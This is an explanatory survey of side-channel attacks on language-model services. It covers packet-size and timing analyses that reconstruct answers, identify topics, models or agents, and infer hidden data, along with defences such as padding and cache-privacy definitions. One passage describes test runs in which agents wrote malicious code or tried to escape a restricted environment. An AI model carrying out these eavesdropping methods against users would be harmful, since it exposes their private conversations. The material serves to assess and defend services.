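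Sabzi and colleagues do this by adapting differential privacy to streams of traffic. They divide time into short intervals and count the bytes that an application sends in each. Two streams are "neighbours" if, over any window of a chosen length, the differences between their counts add up to no more than a chosen number of bytes. For example, over a window of five intervals, one answer might produce 300, 0, 200, 100 and 0 bytes, and another 250, 100, 200, 50 and 0. The differences add up to 200 bytes, so with a limit of 500 they are neighbours. NetShaper then adds random noise to the amount it sends in each interval, using dummy bytes as filler, so that an observer cannot reliably tell neighbours apart.

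The protection weakens as a stream gets longer, because the observer collects more noisy measurements. It also weakens for streams that are further apart than the byte limit. A buyer of such a system needs to know the window and the byte limit as well as ε, because a small ε guarantees little if two typical answers are not neighbours.

NetShaper's adversary controls links on the public internet and can record or alter any traffic that crosses them. The privacy definition doesn't cover internet addresses or which application is running. It also assumes that nobody hostile is inside the private network at either end. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an attacker on the same café Wi-Fi as the user, unless the shaping software runs on the user's own laptop.

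### The fellow tenant: noninterference with a tolerance

In 1982 Goguen and Meseguer described noninterference, a strict requirement that nothing one group of users does changes what another group can see. Stated as a game, this means the total variation between the two worlds is zero.

*Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) applies this idea to shared prompt caches and adds a tolerance. In one world, the victim sends texts that other accounts also use. In the other, random text of the same length replaces every shared text, so the adversary cannot find it in the cache. A service is (β, ε)-secure if the total variation distance between the adversary's views in these two worlds is at most ε. The adversary's budget β limits how many requests and tokens it can send in a burst and sustain over time, and how many requests it can have in progress at once. The limits apply to all its accounts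 together, so opening more accounts does not help unless the total budget grows.

This ε is an advantage, so a bound above 1 guarantees nothing. It behaves like the δ of differential privacy, not the ε. Differential privacy with δ = 0 rules out any observation that is possible in only one of the two worlds, so the adversary can never be certain from a single observation which world it is in. By contrast, a total variation of 0.05 allows the adversary to be certain 5% of the time.

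In this definition, the adversary's view includes the timing and content of every reply to its own requests, along with error codes, token counts and bills. The limit applies to all those requests together, so the adversary can't get round it by repeating a measurement within its budget. The limit must also hold for every possible pattern of traffic, including when the server has no other customers.

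It still assumes that the adversary sees nothing of the victim's packets and nothing of the hardware beyond its effect on the adversary's own replies. It also assumes that the victim's answers have a fixed length, and that the timing and length of the victim's later requests do not depend on what earlier answers said. Sun and Xiao need these restrictions on the victim because a victim who asks more follow-up questions after bad news changes the load on the server, which could reveal the news even if every customer had a separate cache. Ordinary chat users do not behave so regularly, and a (β, ε) guarantee does not cover that kind of leak.

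### A proof covers only the view it assumes

A service can leak even if its privacy proof is correct, when the definition used in the proof omits the channel that leaks. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) concerns a server that runs a language model on a prompt it cannot decrypt. Its theorem limits, for every prompt, how well anyone could tell the server's view in a real run from a simulation made without the prompt. The paper states that the theorem does not cover timing, memory access, or facts such as when a request arrived.

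A definition can also have subtler omissions. *Towards Language-Based Mitigation of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2021) discusses one for programs that communicate over encrypted channels. That definition accounted for timing but not message size, so a program could satisfy it and still reveal its secrets to anyone who measured the size of its messages.

Two recent defences for prompt caches show that a privacy guarantee depends on which replies the adversary's view includes. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) delays replies to suspicious requests so that they arrive as late as they would with an empty cache. Its proof limits what the timing of such a reply reveals about the request it answers. But the cache still saves processing time, so requests queued behind the delayed one can be answered sooner, and the adversary may have sent those too. Sun and Xiao found that the timing of these other replies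 can reveal the cached text even if the timing of the probing request is perfectly disguised.

*Isonomy* (Sun and Xiao, 2026), a follow-up, deliberately uses a narrower definition that compares only the time at which the probing request receives its first token. The definition is limited to services on which customers cannot detect one another's load, and the paper proves that other requests then reveal correspondingly little about the cache. It also provides a test for this condition, which three commercial services passed for the request patterns Sun and Xiao tried. A narrow definition can be reasonable if, as here, the paper states the condition and offers a way to check it.

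### From advantage to the chance of a right guess

An advantage describes a yes-or-no question, whereas a customer may want to know how likely an adversary is to guess a secret with several possible values. Sun and Xiao connect the two. Let T be the largest total variation between the adversary's views under any two candidates, and let m be the prior probability of the likeliest candidate. Then

chance of a right guess ≤ m + (1 − m) · T

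Suppose a patient's prompt names one of four equally likely diagnoses, and T is 0.1. The chance of a right guess is at most

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.325

The formula follows from a comparison with an imaginary service that always behaves as if the diagnosis were the first of the four. Its behaviour reveals nothing about the diagnosis, so the adversary guesses correctly a quarter of the time. The real service behaves differently only when the diagnosis is one of the other three, which happens three-quarters of the time. In those cases, a total variation of 0.1 can raise the chance of a correct guess by at most 0.1.

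A service needs an ε of 0.05, not 0.1, to achieve this, because Sun and Xiao's definition compares each candidate with random text. Going from one candidate to random text may change the view by ε, and going from random text to the other candidate may change it by ε again. The result also requires candidates of equal length, aligned with the blocks in which the cache stores text, and a service that reads content only to look it up in the cache.

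If the adversary is already 90% confident of the diagnosis, the same T gives a limit of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91. The adversary will probably be right, but almost all of its success comes from what it knew beforehand.

The same arithmetic applies to other guarantees. Yan and Zhang's default setting doesn't delay a user's first new request under a sensitive opening, and they limit the chance that this one probe matches the secret. With four equally likely diagnoses, that chance is 0.25. But an adversary whose probe fails can rule out one diagnosis and guess among the other three. If the timing always reveals whether the probe matched, the adversary's overall chance of guessing correctly is 0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.5. The advantage from ruling out one value is negligible for a secret with a million possible values, which is the kind Yan and Zhang had in mind. Their system also has a setting that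 delays the first request, which suits short lists of candidates better.

### Worst case or average

Most attack papers report an average, such as Pouryousef and colleagues' balanced accuracy or McDonald and Bar Or's measure of how well their classifiers rank conversations across a whole test set. Sabzi and colleagues, and Sun and Xiao, instead give definitions that limit the worst case. Salem and colleagues trace this difference to who chooses the target. The game measures the risk to an average user if the challenger picks the target at random, and the risk to the most exposed user if the adversary picks it.

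An attack can have a small average advantage and still expose some people completely. Suppose an attack identifies 5 people out of 100 with certainty and does no better than a coin flip on the other 95. Its average accuracy is 52.5% and its advantage is 0.05. An attack that is right 52.5% of the time about everybody has the same advantage but is close to harmless. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) concludes that advantage alone is not a reliable measure of leakage. Reporting the rates of correct alarms and false alarms separately distinguishes the two attacks, and both rates are also needed to estimate how well an attack would work when the secret it looks for is rare.

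Some papers measure leakage in bits, which is also an average. According to *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic*, a 2018 study found that traffic over the Tor anonymity network revealed about 6.6 bits about which of 100 websites a person was visiting, out of a possible 6.64. A large figure is clear, but a small one can mislead, because a channel that reveals the site completely on one visit in a hundred, and nothing otherwise, leaks less than 0.07 bits on average.

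A defence or a promise to customers should be judged by the worst case, because an adversary can choose its target and when to attack. Sun and Xiao include an idle server among the possible conditions because an attacker may wait for a quiet period while the victim's text is still in the cache. An average suits questions about scale, such as how many conversations an internet provider could classify correctly in a month, or which of two attacks an operator should deal with first. The average should be measured with users and conditions like those of the real service. The 60 prompts that Pouryousef and colleagues wrote or chose for their laboratory are a poor substitute for prompts from the public.

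## An observer on the path: packet sizes and streaming patterns

After fixing the adversary's position and goal, an assessor next checks whether the signal reaches that position. For path observers, most published measurements are of the sizes and arrival times of the pieces of a streamed answer. Researchers call a recording of these sizes and times a trace.

How much an observer can learn from message sizes depends on how the service sends its text. If each message carries one token, the answer "I need more details about your rash." gives the token lengths 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5 and 1 once the observer has subtracted the overhead. In early 2024, ChatGPT instead repeated the whole answer so far in every message, so the sizes rose from 1 to 6, 11, 19, 25, 30, 35 and 36 (plus overhead). The observer could recover the same lengths by subtracting each size from the next. Some services put several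 tokens into one message, which hides the individual lengths. If tokens are sent in pairs, the sentence gives 6, 13, 11 and 6, and the observer can't tell whether 13 stands for 5 and 8 or for 6 and 7. If they are sent in groups of four, the observer sees only 19 and 17.

The time between messages depends on the model, the server's load and, if the service uses speculative decoding, how predictable the text is.

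To interpret a trace, an observer first sends its own prompts to the same service, records the traces, and trains a program on these labelled examples. A classifier gives each new trace one label from a fixed list of topics, models or tasks, for example. A language model can go further and write out a guess at the text, much as it would translate a sentence from another language. Classification works with less detailed traces than reconstruction does, but it can only give answers on its list.

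### Rebuilding answers from token lengths

In 2024 Weiss and colleagues used language models to rebuild answers from token lengths alone. Most word tokens include the space before the word, so a one-character token is almost always a punctuation mark. The team split each list of lengths at these marks into roughly sentence-long pieces. They trained two copies of T5, a language model suited to translation, on answers that GPT-4 had given to more than half a million general questions. One copy guessed the opening sentence, and the other guessed each later sentence using the previous guess as context.

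In the March 2024 preprint by Weiss and colleagues, the attack accurately reconstructed 29% of answers and inferred the topic of 55%. The version published that August gives 27% and 53%, and is the better one to cite. Both published rates describe only the first segment of each answer, which is roughly its first sentence. For whole answers, the attack inferred the topic 38% of the time and closely reconstructed the text about 9% of the time.

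Weiss and colleagues measured success by cosine similarity, a score between −1 and 1 that a separate model calculates for how close two texts are in meaning. They showed 50 pairs of real and reconstructed sentences to 100 people, most of whom thought a reconstruction revealed the content if its similarity exceeded about 0.5. That threshold is generous. One real answer began by saying that certain foods can help with mental focus and productivity. The reconstruction had "weight loss and inflammation" instead, but its score of 0.53 counted as a success. An eavesdropper would have learned that the user asked about food and health but been wrong about the user's problem. The 27% figure uses a threshold of 0.9, so it is a better guide to how often an observer could read the text.

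These tests used token lengths with no errors or gaps. The researchers also tested traffic from four live services. From the first segment, the attack inferred the topic 53.0% of the time for OpenAI's marketplace of custom assistants, but 17.7% of the time for its API (the interface that programs use), which sent tokens in pairs. For Microsoft's Copilot, the rate was 40.9% when no tokens were grouped and 30.2% when the researchers allowed for occasional grouping. The attack worked on Copilot even though the attack's training data came only from GPT-4.

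Much of the attack's success came from training on text written by assistants. When the researchers trained the same system on ordinary web text, its success rate on first segments fell from 53% to 5%. The rate also fell to 28% for answers on topics outside the training collection, so an observer interested in an unusual subject would need to include it in that collection.

The results describe the services before 1 February 2024, when Weiss and colleagues told the vendors about the attack. Most vendors acknowledged the problem and changed their systems within a month. Perplexity, Writesonic, CKSource and Anthropic did not reply to messages sent over six weeks. The researchers published the attack on 14 March.

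### Recognising one topic

Many services now add padding or group their tokens, which makes it harder to rebuild sentences. Whisper Leak (McDonald and Bar Or, November 2025) tests an easier attack, in which an observer tries to pick out conversations about one chosen subject, the legality of money laundering.

The researchers had a language model write 100 phrasings of the question, such as "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?" For each of 28 commercial models, they sent every phrasing 100 times, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They varied the spacing in the repeated prompts to limit the effect of caching. They then trained classifiers on 80 of the phrasings and tested them on the other 20.

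The test therefore measures whether a classifier recognises a new wording of a question it was trained on. All 100 phrasings are about the law, so many of the answers probably begin similarly. A request for help with a suspicious bank transfer might produce quite different traffic.

McDonald and Bar Or scored each classifier by the area under its precision-recall curve. A classifier that ranks every money-laundering conversation above all the others scores 100%, while random ranking scores about 50% because nearly half of the recorded conversations concerned money laundering. The score therefore does not predict how often an alarm would be right when the topic is rare, so the researchers estimated that separately, assuming one target conversation in 10,000. The table gives results for eight of the models. The last two columns are for an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence in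 order.

| Model and host | Estimated tokens per message | Best score | Sizes only | Times only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, Mistral | 1.0 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5 Plus, Alibaba | 4.4 | 99.1% | 99.0% | 63.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, OpenAI | 1.0 | 98.6% | 98.3% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o mini, Microsoft | 1.0 | 93.4% | 81.3% | 81.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic | 6.0 | 91.2% | 80.1% | 80.0% |
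| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google | 17.7 | 84.0% | 76.3% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Google | 55.3 | 83.5% | 78.3% | 81.6% |
| Nova Pro, Amazon | 1.0 | 77.5% | 74.9% | 57.3% |

The paper's text reports 17 models scoring above 98%, but its results table shows 12 above that mark and one exactly on it. Packet sizes were more informative than packet times. With the LSTM, the median model scored about 97% from sizes alone and about 71% from times alone.

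Providers that grouped many tokens into each message generally leaked less. For a 300-token answer, an observer sees about 300 message sizes if the service sends single tokens, but only about 17 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and five or six from Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each grouped message also combines many words, so differences between individual words largely average out. McDonald and Bar Or think these providers probably grouped tokens to reduce the number of network messages, not to protect privacy.

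Grouping is only part of the explanation. Alibaba's Qwen models put more than four tokens into each message and still scored 99%, while Amazon's Nova Pro sent about one token at a time and had one of the lowest scores. The host also matters, since GPT-4o mini scored five points lower on Microsoft's servers than on OpenAI's. A low score may also partly reflect a small training set. Every type of classifier improved as it received more of the 121,111 recordings collected from GPT-4o on Microsoft's servers.

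The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025 and recorded all their results before any provider made changes. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, so the scores for these four describe their services before the fixes. Some other providers declined to act, and several had not replied by November despite repeated messages.

### Padding that stops before the last link

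A provider's padding may not cover the whole route to the user. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed seven common ways of deploying a language model. Of these, the chat websites that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ran themselves had the best protection. The sites grouped and padded their messages, so an observer saw only packets of several thousand bytes, and the researchers did not attack these sites.

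Many companies build their own chatbots on a provider's API. The provider may pad or group the tokens it sends to the company's server, but the company's website software often undoes this and sends the tokens to the user one by one. An observer near the user then sees the length of every token. A company that buys access to a padded API should therefore check the traffic between its server and its users.

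Zhang and colleagues tested the other six arrangements. For each, they sent thousands of medical questions on ten topics and trained a classifier to recognise the topic from the traffic. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The classifier used either token counts (the number of tokens that arrived together) or token counts combined with character lengths. The counts depend on the text because some servers produce several tokens in one step when the text is predictable.

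| Target | How tokens reached the user | Counts only | Counts and lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own chatbot | One per message | 73.3% | 98.2% |
| DeepSeek's API | One to three per message | 72.6% | 93.7% |
| GPT-4o's API | Mostly two per message | 11.0% | 73.0% |
| Chatbot built on a GPT model | One per message | 11.2% | 92.0% |
| Chatbot on the researchers' own server | One per message | 77.7% | 91.6% |
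| API on the researchers' own server | Several per message | 76.5% | 87.4% |

For the two GPT rows, topic accuracy depended heavily on how tokens were sent over the last link. It was 73.0% for the API that sent tokens in pairs and 92.0% for a chatbot that passed them on individually. Results for ten legal topics, with counts and lengths combined, ranged from 80.7% to 92.9%.

NetEcho also tries to rebuild the conversation, including the user's prompt. It looks up earlier exchanges with similar traffic, has a language model write an answer that fits the observed lengths, and generates prompts that could have led to that answer. It then sends these prompts to the service and keeps those whose traffic most resembles the victim's. An observer who sends these prompts is no longer purely passive, but does not interfere with the victim's connection.

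Zhang and colleagues report that the attack succeeded on 95% of conversations on average, where success means at least 50% similarity to the original. That threshold is easy to pass with their data. All the medical prompts followed the same questionnaire format, so the prompts NetEcho looked up at the start already had a cosine similarity of 0.94 to the victim's, and the attack barely improved on that.

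Character-by-character similarity, scored from 0 to 1, better measures how much text the attack recovered. For legal answers, the looked-up examples scored 0.42. The reconstruction raised this to 0.86 for the chatbot built on a GPT model, but only to 0.49 for GPT-4o's API. It reached 0.94 for the chatbot on the researchers' own server, where the attack used the same model as the victim. Nobody outside the provider could do this against a closed commercial model.

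### Identifying the model and the kind of prompt

The largest public collection of such traffic comes from Pouryousef and colleagues, who published it in September 2026. They sent 60 prompts, 100 times each, to ten open models with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters, for a total of 60,000 exchanges. Although their paper's title refers to cloud services, they ran the models on their own server and recorded the packets at the client's network interface, so the traffic never crossed the internet to a commercial service. Their server sent each piece of text as a separate message, and nothing in transit regrouped the messages the way a CDN might.

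The accuracy figures in the paper's summary are higher than those in its results sections. The summary gives 97.7% for identifying the model, 76.7% for the category of prompt and up to 90.7% for the task of a group of agents, while the results sections give 95.7%, between 65% and 67%, and about 86%. The lower figures are safer to use because the results sections also describe how the researchers obtained them. For the six prompt categories, the advantage over guessing is about 0.61 at 67% accuracy, compared with 0.72 at 76.7%.

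The strongest clue to the model's identity was the pattern of bursts (runs of packets travelling in the same direction). The classifier identified the model 94.2% of the time from burst features alone. It could even separate two models that shared an underlying network but differed in their further training.

Some of this signal may come from the server software. The size of the smallest burst was almost constant for each model and took eight different values across the ten models. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that fixed messages, such as the one that ends a stream, could explain this. For example, the length of a message that contains the model's name would depend on the length of the name. A commercial service with different software would leave a different pattern, which an observer would have to learn separately.

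The fingerprint was also sensitive to changes in how people used the models. Paraphrasing the prompts reduced accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, reduced it to between 75.0% and 88.8%. Adding more candidate models made less difference, with accuracy falling from 98.5% for five models to 92.2% for twenty.

The researchers tested how well the classifier could sort prompts into summarisation, code generation, mathematics, logic puzzles, technical explanation and adversarial requests, using only prompts it had not seen in training. From the size of the request alone, it identified the category 51.7% of the time, largely because summarisation prompts contained the text to summarise. Their median size was 1,388 bytes, whereas the other categories had medians between 78 and 283 bytes. Because users can easily change the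 length of a prompt, the researchers also tested the classifier on the answers alone, and it was correct 67.4% of the time. It most often confused code generation with mathematics, as both tend to produce long answers with many steps.

### Traffic from agents

An agent's traffic also depends on what it does besides writing text. A web search produces a burst of data, a pause and then another burst as the agent writes its summary. When it generates an image, it may send a short description, pause and then send a large file. Padding each token leaves these patterns largely intact.

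A separate group, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), used such patterns in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* to recognise specialised assistants of the kind people publish on ChatGPT. These assistants share a web address, so the site name does not show which one a person is using. The group's system, AgentPrint, counts the packets and bytes in short time slices and passes the counts to a neural network.

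AgentPrint distinguished 50 agents with an F1 score of 0.866. F1 combines precision and recall and is high only if both are high. The researchers designed their prompts to trigger each agent's special functions. An email-writing agent that receives a casual health question may answer only in text, and its traffic then looks like any other assistant's. The score is therefore most relevant to people who use agents for their intended purpose. The researchers also assumed that the user was talking to one agent at a time and that other browsing did not interfere.

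The researchers then asked what an observer could learn from the set of agents that someone uses over weeks or months. They simulated 3,306 users in occupations where language models are especially useful, and sorted the occupations into 12 groups. The correct group was among AgentPrint's top three guesses for 73.9% of these users. Three random guesses would be right 25% of the time if the groups were equally common. Accuracy fell to 58.9% when the simulation covered all 923 occupations in the database. It was 69.1% for 49 real people, but that test used their stated preferences for agents, so it is weak evidence of how well the method would work on months of their real traffic.

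Pouryousef and colleagues studied groups of two to five agents that worked together on tasks such as fixing software or analysing contracts. The number of runs is 2,838 in the paper's summary but 3,970 in its description of the data. Every agent used the same small model on the researchers' server. The observer saw the traffic between the agents and the model, but not the messages between agents. Its classifier identified which of ten tasks a group was working on about 86% of the time, and between 66.5% and 78.0% of the time if it could see only one agent's traffic. Accuracy averaged 52% when the researchers trained the classifier on groups with a central planner and tested it on groups whose agents talked directly to one another, or the reverse.

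Results on a newer dataset are less impressive. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,114 runs of agents on rented cloud servers and tested 13 existing traffic-analysis methods. The observer they consider is a company checking what its own agents are doing, but an eavesdropper with the same view could use the same methods.

- **Harmful or harmless.** All 13 methods were right more than 90% of the time. However, 189 of the 209 test runs were harmless, so a program that always answered "harmless" would have scored 90.4%. One method caught only 3 of the 20 harmful runs and had exactly that score. Four methods caught nearly every attack on a website, but none of the runs in which the agent wrote malicious code or tried to escape from a restricted environment. Those runs looked like ordinary programming.
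- **Type of work.** The best method identified the right one of five types 72.7% of the time, and the worst 43.1%. Checking scientific evidence and answering general questions were easy to confuse, since both involve searching, reading and writing a reply.
- **Individual steps.** The methods sorted single steps, such as a search or a file download, into 47 groups with an accuracy between 35.5% and 46.2%. Always answering "search" would have been right about 25% of the time.

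The traffic to the model was the most useful for identifying the type of work. When Li and colleagues removed all other traffic, eight of the methods became more accurate, by an average of 5.6 percentage points. An observer who sees only the connection between a company and its model provider may therefore do at least as well as one who sees all the traffic.

An observer who only wants to know which program is running may not need packet sizes or streaming patterns. According to *Detecting Shadow AI*, JA3 and JA4, standard fingerprints of how a program opens a TLS connection, characterise the software library it uses.

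### What each study assumes about the observer

All these studies give the observer advantages that a real observer might not have. The table shows where the labelled examples came from, how the observer knows where one exchange ends and the next begins, whether the test was a closed world (every sample belongs to a class the adversary trained on), and where the recording took place.

| Study | Labelled examples | Separating exchanges | Closed world? | Capture point |
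|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weiss and colleagues | Public collection of GPT-4 answers, in English | Patterns that mark the start and end of an answer on each service | No fixed list of answers, but most tests used topics from the training collection | Error-free token lengths for the main result, traffic from four live services for the others |
| McDonald and Bar Or | Own queries to each model | Separate recording of each answer | Two classes, one topic against Quora questions | Cloud machines that sent the queries |
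| Zhang and colleagues, NetEcho | 5,000 to 10,000 own queries to each target | One question and answer per trace | Yes, ten topics in the main test | Connection between user and service, with some details taken from the readable text |
| Zhang and colleagues, AgentPrint | Own prompts to each agent | One agent at a time, with a visible start | Both closed and open | Assumed to be the user's local network or the path |
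| Pouryousef and colleagues | Own queries to the same models on the same server | Known start and end times | Yes | Client's network interface, or inside the server for groups of agents |
| Li and colleagues | Runs of the same 20 tasks | Isolated network for each run, and the agent's own log for each step | Yes | Cloud machines that ran the agents |

Separating one exchange from the next is harder than it may appear from the table. A laptop often has several tabs and programs open, and one connection can carry several questions in a row. A long pause could mean that the model is still reasoning, that an agent is waiting for a tool, or that the answer has ended. Weiss and colleagues found that some services marked the start and end of answers with recognisable packets, but a provider can change these at any time. Li and colleagues took the boundaries between steps from the agent's own log,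 which a network observer cannot read, so an eavesdropper would probably do worse than even their modest results for individual steps.

Of the results in the table, AgentPrint's is the clearest test of what happens when users do something the observer has not prepared for. When the test included agents from outside the list of 50, the median F1 score fell from above 0.85 to slightly above 0.80. That loss is small, but there are many other agents. ChatGPT alone had more than 755,000 published assistants in October 2024.

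All six teams recorded traffic they generated themselves. None measured strangers' conversations from a café router or inside an internet provider, where other traffic would be mixed in. An operator can narrow this gap for its own service by having test accounts send known prompts and recording the packets at the point where the threat model places the observer. The recording should include the last link to the user and any gateway or CDN on the way.

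## Response times measured across the internet

Many machine-learning services do not stream their answers. A skin-cancer classifier or a credit check returns one short result, and a program that translates documents overnight can wait for the complete text. Someone timing such a service gets one measurement per request, the delay between request and response. A path observer can measure this delay for other people's requests, and customers can measure it for their own.

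The delay reveals a secret only if the server's work depends on the secret and the difference is still noticeable where the adversary's clock is. Bozzolan, Olliaro and colleagues (2026), in *Queuing for Secrets*, distinguish a request's service time, which is how long it would take with the server to itself, from its response time, which also includes competing with other requests. A remote adversary measures the sum of three parts:

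measured delay = service time + waiting time + network delay

The secret affects the service time, and the other two parts mostly add noise.

### How many measurements an adversary needs

Suppose requests with one secret take d milliseconds longer on average than requests with another, and timings of identical requests scatter with a standard deviation of s. An average of n timings scatters by only s/√n, and the difference between two such averages scatters by s√(2/n). To tell the two groups apart reliably, the adversary needs d to be several times larger than that scatter. Solving for n gives the usual sample-size rule:

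n ≈ 2 · ((z<sub>1</sub> + z<sub>2</sub>) · s / d)² timings per group

The values z<sub>1</sub> and z<sub>2</sub> set the error rates in the two directions, and both are 1.645 for 5% errors each way. The table assumes s = 40 ms. Its last column is for an adversary that already knows both typical times, observes one response time, and considers the two secrets equally likely beforehand.

| Gap d | Timings per group for 5% errors | Chance of being right from one timing |
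|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | about 1,385 | 52% |
| 50 ms | about 14 | 73% |
| 132 ms | 2 | 95% |

Detecting a gap one-tenth as large takes a hundred times as many timings. An adversary that sends its own requests can collect 1,385 timings if the rate limit allows, as can a fellow tenant who times a shared cache. Someone who watches a patient upload one photograph gets only one timing and can learn almost nothing from a 5 ms gap.

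Some adversaries can make the victim repeat a request. Bozzolan and colleagues study web pages that make a visitor's browser send requests to another site and time the replies. The other site treats these requests as the visitor's own, so the page's owner can use the reply times to find out whether the visitor is logged in there. In their tests the page could take up to 20 timings.

The rule assumes that timings are independent and equally noisy. If an operator times one group in the morning and the other at night, any difference between the groups may be mostly due to the time of day.

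### Networks that stop early

Adaptive neural networks do less arithmetic for easy pictures, whereas ordinary ones do nearly the same amount for every picture. Some adaptive networks, for example, have several exits and return an answer from an early layer if the confidence score there is high enough. If one kind of picture tends to be easy, a fast reply suggests that the picture was of that kind.

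Akinsanya and Brennan (2024), in *Timing Channels in Adaptive Neural Networks*, tested six adaptive designs on image tasks, including telling benign skin moles from malignant ones. Their observer is on the same network as the victim and sees when the picture goes out and when the result comes back. It also uses its own account to time pictures whose diagnosis it knows. For comparison, they timed three ordinary neural networks on the mole task, and guesses based on those timings were right no more than half the time.

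The client and server were first on one local network, where a round trip took about 1.35 ms. The server was then moved to a Google data centre about 700 miles away, with a round trip of 13.1 ms and a standard deviation of 1.1 ms. The table gives the results for moles, where guessing is right 50% of the time. Its last column covers the group of similar reply times for which the observer was most accurate.

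| Design | All pictures, local network | All pictures, internet | Best group, internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branchy-AlexNet | 70.4% | 68.2% | 84.9% right, on 27% of pictures |
| RANet | 72.3% | 68.8% | 86.5% right, on 23% of pictures |
| MSDNet | 68.1% | 63.9% | 83.0% right, on 20% of pictures |
| SDNet | 63.9% | 64.6% | 67.0% right, on 47% of pictures |
| SkipNet | 54.6% | 59.7% | 75.0% right, on 10% of pictures |

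The extra distance made little difference to the leak. Two designs leaked slightly more over the internet, so differences of a few points are probably chance. In every design except SkipNet, the fastest replies were mostly for benign moles, because the early layers had learned to recognise those best. The observer could therefore be most certain about people with benign moles. For RANet's slower replies, which covered the other 77% of pictures, the observer was right only 62.6% of the time.

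An observer who sees a single upload would probably not reach these accuracies. Akinsanya and Brennan timed each picture ten times over the internet and used the average, which cuts random noise to about a third. Their server also handled one request at a time, so other people's pictures did not delay the reply.

The operator's settings also affect the leak. On the local network, the attacker's guesses were 95% correct for RANet's best group, which covered 23% of the pictures. With looser exit rules, RANet ran faster and those figures fell to 75% and 1.4%, but the accuracy of its own diagnoses also fell, from 87.0% to 84.1%.

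### Post-processing that depends on what the model found

Response times can also vary because of work done after the neural network has finished. An object detector usually proposes several overlapping boxes for each object in a picture. A step called non-maximum suppression keeps the best box, discards those that overlap it, and repeats with the remaining boxes. The work grows roughly with the number of objects multiplied by the number of boxes, so a picture of a crowded street takes longer to process than one of an empty street.

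*The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference* (Biton, Misra and colleagues, 2023) measured how long YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, takes to remove duplicate boxes after its neural network runs. The network always took the same time for pictures of the same size, but the clean-up took longer when there were more boxes. For pictures of a single object, the rank correlation between clean-up time and number of boxes was 0.83 (1 would mean that more boxes always took longer). A confident detector also leaves more boxes to clean up, so the delay reveals information about confidence scores that the service may not return.

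The adversary times its own pictures, so it learns about the model, not other customers. One of Biton and colleagues' attacks tests whether a collection of pictures was in the training data. After the researchers copied each picture 25 times into a larger image, the clean-up took 75 seconds or more for 6.8% of training pictures and 2.9% of others. At those rates, timing a single picture reveals very little. By the same reasoning as the sample-size rule, an adversary would need several hundred pictures from the collection.

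Copying a picture many times enlarges d, which can save an adversary many repetitions, but only an adversary that chooses the input can do this. With 49 copies, the correlation between clean-up time and the number of boxes rose from 0.83 to 0.90.

The training-data test used a clock on the machine that ran the detector. Biton and colleagues also timed the detector from a separate client over a virtual private network, and the correlation was only slightly lower. They do not report the distance or the network noise, but delays this long would be easy to measure from anywhere.

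### Private records fetched behind the scenes

A request to a fraud check or a medical decision service may contain little more than a customer or patient number. The service looks up the person's record and feeds it to the model, and the caller sees only the decision. For instance, an insurer may be allowed to ask whether a treatment is covered but not to read the diagnosis.

*FeatureBleed* (Asher, Dizani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the caller might learn the hidden record anyway. Modern processors save time by skipping multiplications by zero. Different records produce different numbers of zeros inside the model, so their running times differ slightly. In a test on hospital records, the researchers used these differences to guess which of ten kinds of surgery a patient had undergone. They were right about 61% of the time on two kinds of Intel hardware and 70.3% on an Nvidia A100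 GPU, compared with 10% for random guessing. Accuracy varied by operation, from 99% for Caesarean sections to 24% for blood-vessel surgery.

It is unclear how much of this success came from timing. The classifier also received the model's decision and the patient's non-sensitive details, and Asher and colleagues report no result for the same classifier without the timings. If those details include age and sex, a Caesarean section would be much easier to guess than most operations.

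There is also little evidence that the attack works remotely. The gaps between records were usually 20,000 to 30,000 processor cycles, or 7 to 10 microseconds on a 3 GHz processor. Asher and colleagues argue that such gaps are easy to measure remotely because they are about a hundred times larger than those in earlier remote attacks on processors. But they don't describe any network or quantify network noise.

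By the sample-size rule, an adversary needs roughly 262,000 timings per group to detect a gap of 10 microseconds with the 1.1 ms of noise that Akinsanya and Brennan measured, and almost 350 million with 40 ms of noise. The attack is not impossible, because the caller can repeat a request about the same patient, but an operator should notice a quarter of a million lookups of one record.

The leak may be larger in bigger models. Asher and colleagues report the gap divided by the noise, which is d/s in the sample-size rule. This ratio rose from 0.2 for a model with 17,000 parameters to 4.8 for one with about a million, and accuracy rose from 53% to 99%. The increase was uneven, as a model with 265,000 parameters leaked less than one with 83,000. Network noise would lower all these ratios for a remote caller.

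### Answers whose length depends on the class or language

*Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024) uses total response time to estimate the number of tokens in an answer, since longer answers take longer to write. For four open models on the researchers' own hardware, the correlation between time and token count was at least 0.987. An observer on the network path sees how many bytes went in each direction and how long the answer took. The answer arrives in one piece, so there is no streaming pattern to observe.

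An observer can often infer the target language of a translation because models split some languages into many more tokens than others. The bytes produced per second and the length of the translation relative to the original therefore both vary by language. With the client in Ohio and the model in Oregon, the observer's guesses were right 83.2% of the time on average for Tower, a model that handles ten languages. The observer always recognised Chinese, Russian and Korean, but was right only 51.8% of the time when it guessed Spanish, which is easy to confuse with closely related languages.

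The observer needed 50 translation requests from the same person, all into the same language, to do this well. In a version of the test that used exact token counts, the observer succeeded 48.0% of the time after one request, 66.3% after ten and 82.5% after fifty. A path observer cannot make a user send repeated requests, but an office that translates letters into one language all day sends them in its normal work.

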